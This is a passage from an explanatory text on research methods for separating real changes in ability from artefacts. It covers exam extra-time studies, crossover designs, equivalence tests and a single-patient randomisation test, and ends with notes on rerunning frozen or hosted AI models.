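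A single patient can sometimes provide a concurrent control. To find out whether practising words helps, a speech therapist could randomly pick 40 words from a list of 80, practise only those with the patient, and test all 80 in June. If the number correct rises from 12 to 22 for the practised words and from 12 to 14 for the others, healing and alertness can explain a gain of two words but not the other eight. If practising some words also helps the patient with related ones, this comparison will underestimate the benefit.

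### Who gains from extra time?

Education researchers use a similar design to study exam accommodations, but they compare two groups instead of two dates. They test students with and without a disability under both standard and altered conditions. Extra time is one of the most studied alterations. Students who receive it usually get 25% more time in England, while 50% is more common in the United States.

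The interaction hypothesis predicts that an accommodation will raise the scores of students who need it and leave other students' scores unchanged. Suppose extra time raises the average of students with a disability from 50 to 60, while other students score 65 either way. Then the standard time limit probably kept students with a disability, but not the others, from showing what they knew. If both groups instead gain ten points, the time limit lowers everyone's scores. Giving extra time only to students with a disability would then give them an advantage over others who would also have benefited from it.

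In *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance* (2003), Sireci, Li and Scarpati looked for this pattern in about 40 studies of students with disabilities and students still learning English. Most studies relevant to the hypothesis found that every group gained, but the students the accommodation was meant to help usually gained more. They therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, that both groups may gain but the target group gains more. Researchers also call this second pattern a differential boost.

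Students with disabilities can gain only slightly more from extra time than other students. Sireci and colleagues cite a 1999 meta-analysis by Chiu and Pearson, in which extra time raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations among students with disabilities and 0.30 among others. In Zuriff's review of five experiments, students with learning disabilities did better with extra time in 31 of 32 comparisons, but students without disabilities also did better in half of them.

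More recent reviews report mixed results. Cuff, Keys and colleagues (2025), in *Extra time in assessments*, reviewed 37 studies for Ofqual, England's examinations regulator. Most found some benefit, but how much and for whom depended on the test and the students. NCEO's *Extended Time*, a 2026 fact sheet from an American research centre, counts 11 studies with positive effects, three with mixed effects and 12 with no significant effect, and calls the evidence inconclusive. Such a count can understate a treatment's effect, because a small study may easily miss a real benefit.

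Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in time limits. When most students can finish within the standard time, extra minutes help few people. In several studies by Lewandowski and colleagues, the limits were so tight that nobody had enough time even with the extension, and students without disabilities gained more. A student who works faster can answer more questions in each extra minute. Cuff and colleagues also point out that extra time cannot help students who don't know the material.

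### Comparing two gains

A common mistake is to test each group's gain separately and then compare whether the gains are statistically significant. Suppose students with a disability gain 6 points and others gain 3, each with a standard error of 2.5. The gain of 6 is statistically significant and the gain of 3 is not. But the difference between the gains is only 3 points, with a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5, so it could easily be due to chance. A researcher who claims a differential boost has to test that difference.

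Runyan's 1991 study of 16 college students with learning disabilities and 15 without had this weakness. She tested the groups separately and recorded each student's reading score after 20 minutes and again when the student finished. Only the students with learning disabilities gained significantly. Zuriff also pointed out that students who finished within 20 minutes could not improve their scores afterwards. This limited how much the faster group could gain.

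Reviewers have described the same experiment differently. In 2001 Schulte and colleagues gave a mathematics test with and without accommodations to 43 students with disabilities and 43 without. Sireci and colleagues report a medium-sized gain in overall scores for the students with disabilities and a small one for the others. Cuff and colleagues also list the study as evidence that students with disabilities benefit more, but NCEO lists it as showing no differential effect on total scores. The reviews may differ because one group's average gain can be larger than the other's without the difference being statistically significant.

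The groups also need careful selection. Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students* that many students who need more time never ask for it, because of stigma or because they don't know they can. If these students are in the comparison group, they raise its average gain from extra time and make a differential boost harder to detect.

Comparing students who happened to use extra time with those who did not is even less reliable. In *Extended Time Accommodation and the Academic, Behavioral, and Psychological Outcomes of Students* (2023), Wei and Zhang studied eighth graders with learning disabilities. Students who were given extra time and used it scored higher in mathematics than students who were not given it, and those who were given it but did not use it scored lowest. Being given time they did not use is unlikely to have lowered students'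 scores, so the groups probably differed in effort, knowledge or some other respect.

An altered test can produce a differential boost even if it no longer measures the same capacity. Having a reading test read aloud, for example, may help the weakest readers most. Researchers can look for this problem by checking whether scores predict something outside the test. Sireci and colleagues describe a study in which SAT scores obtained with extra time tended to overpredict the first-year college grades of students with learning disabilities. Extra time may have raised those scores too much, but the researchers could not account for differences in the courses students took.

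### Crossovers and the algebra of order

If everyone takes a test first by speaking and then by using eye gaze, practice can raise their gaze scores and tiredness can lower them. A crossover avoids this by randomly assigning half the people to start with each format. Because each person serves as their own control, a crossover can theoretically use half as many people, or fewer, and be as precise as a comparison between separate groups, according to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*.

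Let *F* be the number of points that eye gaze adds compared with speech, and *P* the number that any second session adds. *P* is called the period effect, and it is negative if people get tired. The average change from the first session to the second is then:

speech first, gaze second: *F* + *P*

gaze first, speech second: *P* − *F*

Subtracting the second change from the first cancels *P* and leaves 2*F*, so half the difference is the format effect. Adding the two changes leaves 2*P*, so half the sum is the period effect. For example, if one group rises from 12 to 24 and the other falls from 21 to 15, the changes are +12 and −6. The format effect is then (12 + 6) / 2 = 9 points, and the period effect is (12 − 6) / 2 = 3 points.

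Sireci and colleagues report results from students with disabilities who took American college admission tests once with standard time and once with extra time. The table applies the same algebra to the students' average score changes. The last column gives the gains for students without disabilities who took the SAT twice with standard time, and for students in general who took the ACT twice.

| Test | Standard time, then extra | Extra time, then standard | Calculated effect of extra time | Calculated period effect | Other students' gain on retesting |
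|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAT mathematics | +38.1 | −6.1 | 22.1 | 16.0 | 11.8 |
| SAT verbal | +44.6 | −8.6 | 26.6 | 18.0 | 12.9 |
| ACT | +3.2 | −0.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the full 38.1-point gain in SAT mathematics to extra time. Subtracting the 11.8 points that other students gained on retesting lowers the estimate to 26.3, and the crossover calculation gives 22.1.

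Even the 22.1 figure is uncertain because nobody randomly assigned the order of standard and extra time. About 42% of the SAT students with learning disabilities had standard time first, while 9% had extra time first. Some students may have asked for extra time because their first score was unusually low, in which case regression to the mean would also have raised their second score. Random assignment would have made the two groups similar on average.

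Carryover, the lingering effect of one condition on the next, is a problem even with random assignment. Suppose people who use eye gaze first learn to examine the pictures more carefully, which adds *C* points to their later spoken score. Their change becomes *P* − *F* + *C*, and half the difference between the groups becomes *F* − *C*/2. In the numerical example, a carryover of 4 points would raise the second group's spoken score from 15 to 19. The calculated format effect would fall from 9 to 7, while the real effect would still be 9. If speech had an equally large effect on later gaze scores, the two carryovers would cancel out.

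*A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* tested a dementia drug and found possible carryover. Scores on a calculation test just before the first treatment period differed significantly from those just before the second, so the researchers used only the first period for that test. This avoided any carryover, but the researchers could no longer compare patients with themselves on that test.

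*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* recommends crossover designs only when the condition is stable and the treatment acts quickly and wears off soon after it stops. Switching a patient between answering by speech and answering by gaze often meets these requirements. Speech therapy does not, because the patient still knows the relearned words when the next period starts.

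### Different forms and rules set in advance

Alternate forms limit practice effects, but one form may be easier than another. If everyone answers form A aloud and form B by gaze, the examiner cannot tell a format effect from a difference in difficulty. Each form should appear equally often with each format and in each position in the testing order.

*Efficacy of Extended Time on Exams for College Students and Applicants* (Malcon, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind in Brazil. Students with and without attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) take three 12-question forms of an exam, with time limits of 40, 50 and 60 minutes. The researchers randomise the order of the forms and of the time limits. By March 2026 they had enrolled 60 students with ADHD and 43 without, but they have not published results.

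The trial may be too small for its main question. Malcon and colleagues calculated that they needed 80 people to detect a moderate change within individuals. With two equal groups, the difference between the groups' gains has twice the standard error of the overall average gain. Detecting a difference of the same size would therefore take four times as many people.

Blinded scoring prevents the scorer's expectations from influencing the result. An examiner who hopes that a stroke patient has recovered may accept a slurred "anchor" in June that they would have rejected in January. One assistant can watch recordings in random order and write down which picture the patient chose, without knowing the right answer or the date. Another can then mark the list without knowing which test format was used. The examiner who gives the test should not know which picture is correct either.

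The examiner should also decide in advance how long a gaze must last to count, how to score a missing answer, and when to stop testing. If drowsy sessions do not count, someone should judge drowsiness before seeing the score. Otherwise the examiner can easily find a reason to drop a bad session in June but keep one in January. Trying several scoring rules and reporting the best one produces false positives, much as repeated examinations do.

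A plan protects against this only if researchers write it before they see the results. Malcon and colleagues registered their trial and set out their main analysis in the protocol. They published the protocol in June 2026, three months after they began analysing data, so readers should compare it with the original registration.

### When are two formats equivalent?

Finding no significant difference between two formats does not show that they are equivalent, though researchers often conclude that it does. A study can miss a large difference because it has too few participants or because scores vary a lot, so studies with these weaknesses would most easily lead to that conclusion.

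Before starting an equivalence test, researchers must choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. In the usual version, two formats count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their average difference lies within the margin.

In the table, the average difference between two formats is always 1 point, the differences between each person's two scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the margin is 3 points in either direction.

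| People tested | 95% confidence interval | Significant difference? | 90% confidence interval | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| 16 | −3.3 to 5.3 | No | −2.5 to 4.5 | Not shown |
| 100 | −0.6 to 2.6 | No | −0.3 to 2.3 | Yes |
| 400 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Yes | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes |

With 16 people, the average difference could be more than 4 points, so the absence of a significant difference is weak evidence that the difference is small. With 400, the difference is significant but too small to matter by the chosen margin.

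Malcon and colleagues' pilot study is a recent example of the mistake. They gave all three forms to 30 students to check that the forms were equivalent, and reported no significant differences. But the p-value for forms A and B was 0.07 before correction for multiple comparisons. A difference of the same relative size among the 103 people enrolled in the full trial would have a p-value of roughly 0.001. The pilot therefore does not show that the forms are equally difficult, though they may be. Randomising which form goes with which time limit should keep any difference in difficulty from favouring one time limit.

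A successful equivalence test shows only that two formats give similar average scores in the group tested. As the cerebral palsy studies showed, the formats can still give different scores for individuals or for patients unlike the volunteers.

### One patient, six days

Clinicians often need an answer for one patient, and randomisation can help then too. Suppose the stroke patient takes a short test in each format on each of six days, with a rest between the two tests. Each morning the examiner tosses a coin to decide which format comes first.

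| Day | First format | Speech score | Gaze score | Gaze minus speech |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Speech | 12 | 20 | +8 |
| 2 | Gaze | 9 | 16 | +7 |
| 3 | Gaze | 14 | 23 | +9 |
| 4 | Speech | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | Speech | 13 | 23 | +10 |
| 6 | Gaze | 12 | 18 | +6 |

The patient did badly in both formats on day 4, perhaps after a poor night's sleep. Comparing the formats within each day prevents that bad day from skewing the result towards either one. The daily differences add up to 39 points, an average of 6.5 in favour of gaze.

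A randomisation test calculates how often the coin alone would produce such a result. If the format made no difference, the patient would have got the same first and second scores each day whichever way the coin fell. The coin would only have decided which score was labelled "gaze", so the opposite toss would have reversed the sign of that day's difference. Six tosses have 64 (2⁶) equally likely outcomes.

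Only two of the 64 patterns give a total of 39 or more: the actual pattern and the one that reverses day 4, which gives 41. The probability of a total that high is therefore 2/64, or 3.1%. But gaze could also have made the patient's scores worse, so the examiner should also count totals of −39 or lower. This doubles the probability to 6.3%, just above the usual 5% limit.

The examiner cannot fix this by adding days until the result becomes significant, because the number of days was part of the plan. An eight-day plan would have allowed for one bad day. It would have had 256 possible patterns, and if only the smallest difference had favoured speech, the two-sided probability would have been 4/256, or 1.6%. With five days, even a perfect result has a two-sided probability of 2/32, or 6.3%, so the test could never reach significance.

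This test relies on the coin tosses, so it does not need to assume that sessions are independent, an assumption that caused trouble in the EEG studies. Carryover can still distort the size of the difference, for example if speaking tires the patient more than using gaze does. According to *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, carryover is hard to estimate in a single-participant trial when the person switches treatments only a few times. The result also applies only to this patient during this period.

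Researchers can randomise the order of speech and gaze tests within each month, but the January tests always come before the June tests. Randomisation can therefore show which format works better in each month, but not why scores changed between January and June.

### Rerunning an AI model

Researchers can avoid many of these problems when testing a frozen AI model. A person carries practice and fatigue from one session to the next, but researchers can reset the model before trying each format, so there is no period effect to cancel. They still need repeated runs if its answers vary at random.

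A frozen model can also serve as a control for the test itself. Suppose its score rises from 60% to 66% after someone updates the harness or the scoring program. The model has not changed, so if random variation is too small to explain the rise, the new software probably caused it.

A company that hosts a model may change it without telling users. A researcher who tries one prompt in March and another in June has the same problem as the examiner with the stroke patient, and should run both prompts on both dates. Some hosted chatbots also carry over information from earlier conversations, so the researcher should switch that feature off. Even then, a later version may have been trained on the questions. New, unpublished questions can guard against this, much as alternate forms limit practice effects in people.

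### Explanations and their controls

Several of these explanations may be true at once, and some predict similar patterns. For example, practice and recovery both raise later scores in every format. An examiner may therefore need more than one control from the table.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Control that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The response format hid the capacity | One format gives higher scores on the same date | Both formats on each date, in random order |
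| The capacity changed | Scores rise or fall in every format that works, even with new items | Both formats and alternate forms on each date |
| Arousal differed | Scores vary within a week and follow alertness | Repeated sessions at the same time of day, with alertness rated first |
| Practice raised the score | Scores rise more on repeated items than on new ones | Alternate forms and a comparison group tested as often |
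| Recovery happened without the treatment | Treated and untreated people improve equally | A randomised concurrent control group |
| The low starting score was partly bad luck | Scores rise at the next test even if nothing has changed | Several tests before the change |
| One form was easier | High scores go with that form in either format | Each form used equally often with each format |
| The subject guessed | Scores stay near the chance level | The same number of choices in each format, and enough items to detect scores above chance |
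| The response method does not work for the subject | The subject also fails on things they certainly know | A positive control with familiar items |
| The method reports responses that are not there | Positive results appear without a question or command | A sham control |
| A helper supplied the answer | Answers match what the helper saw | Different items shown to helper and subject |
| The scoring changed | The same recorded answers receive different scores | Blinded rescoring of all answers under one fixed rule |
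| The company changed its AI model | The same prompts give different results on different dates | Old prompts repeated on each date, alongside a frozen model |
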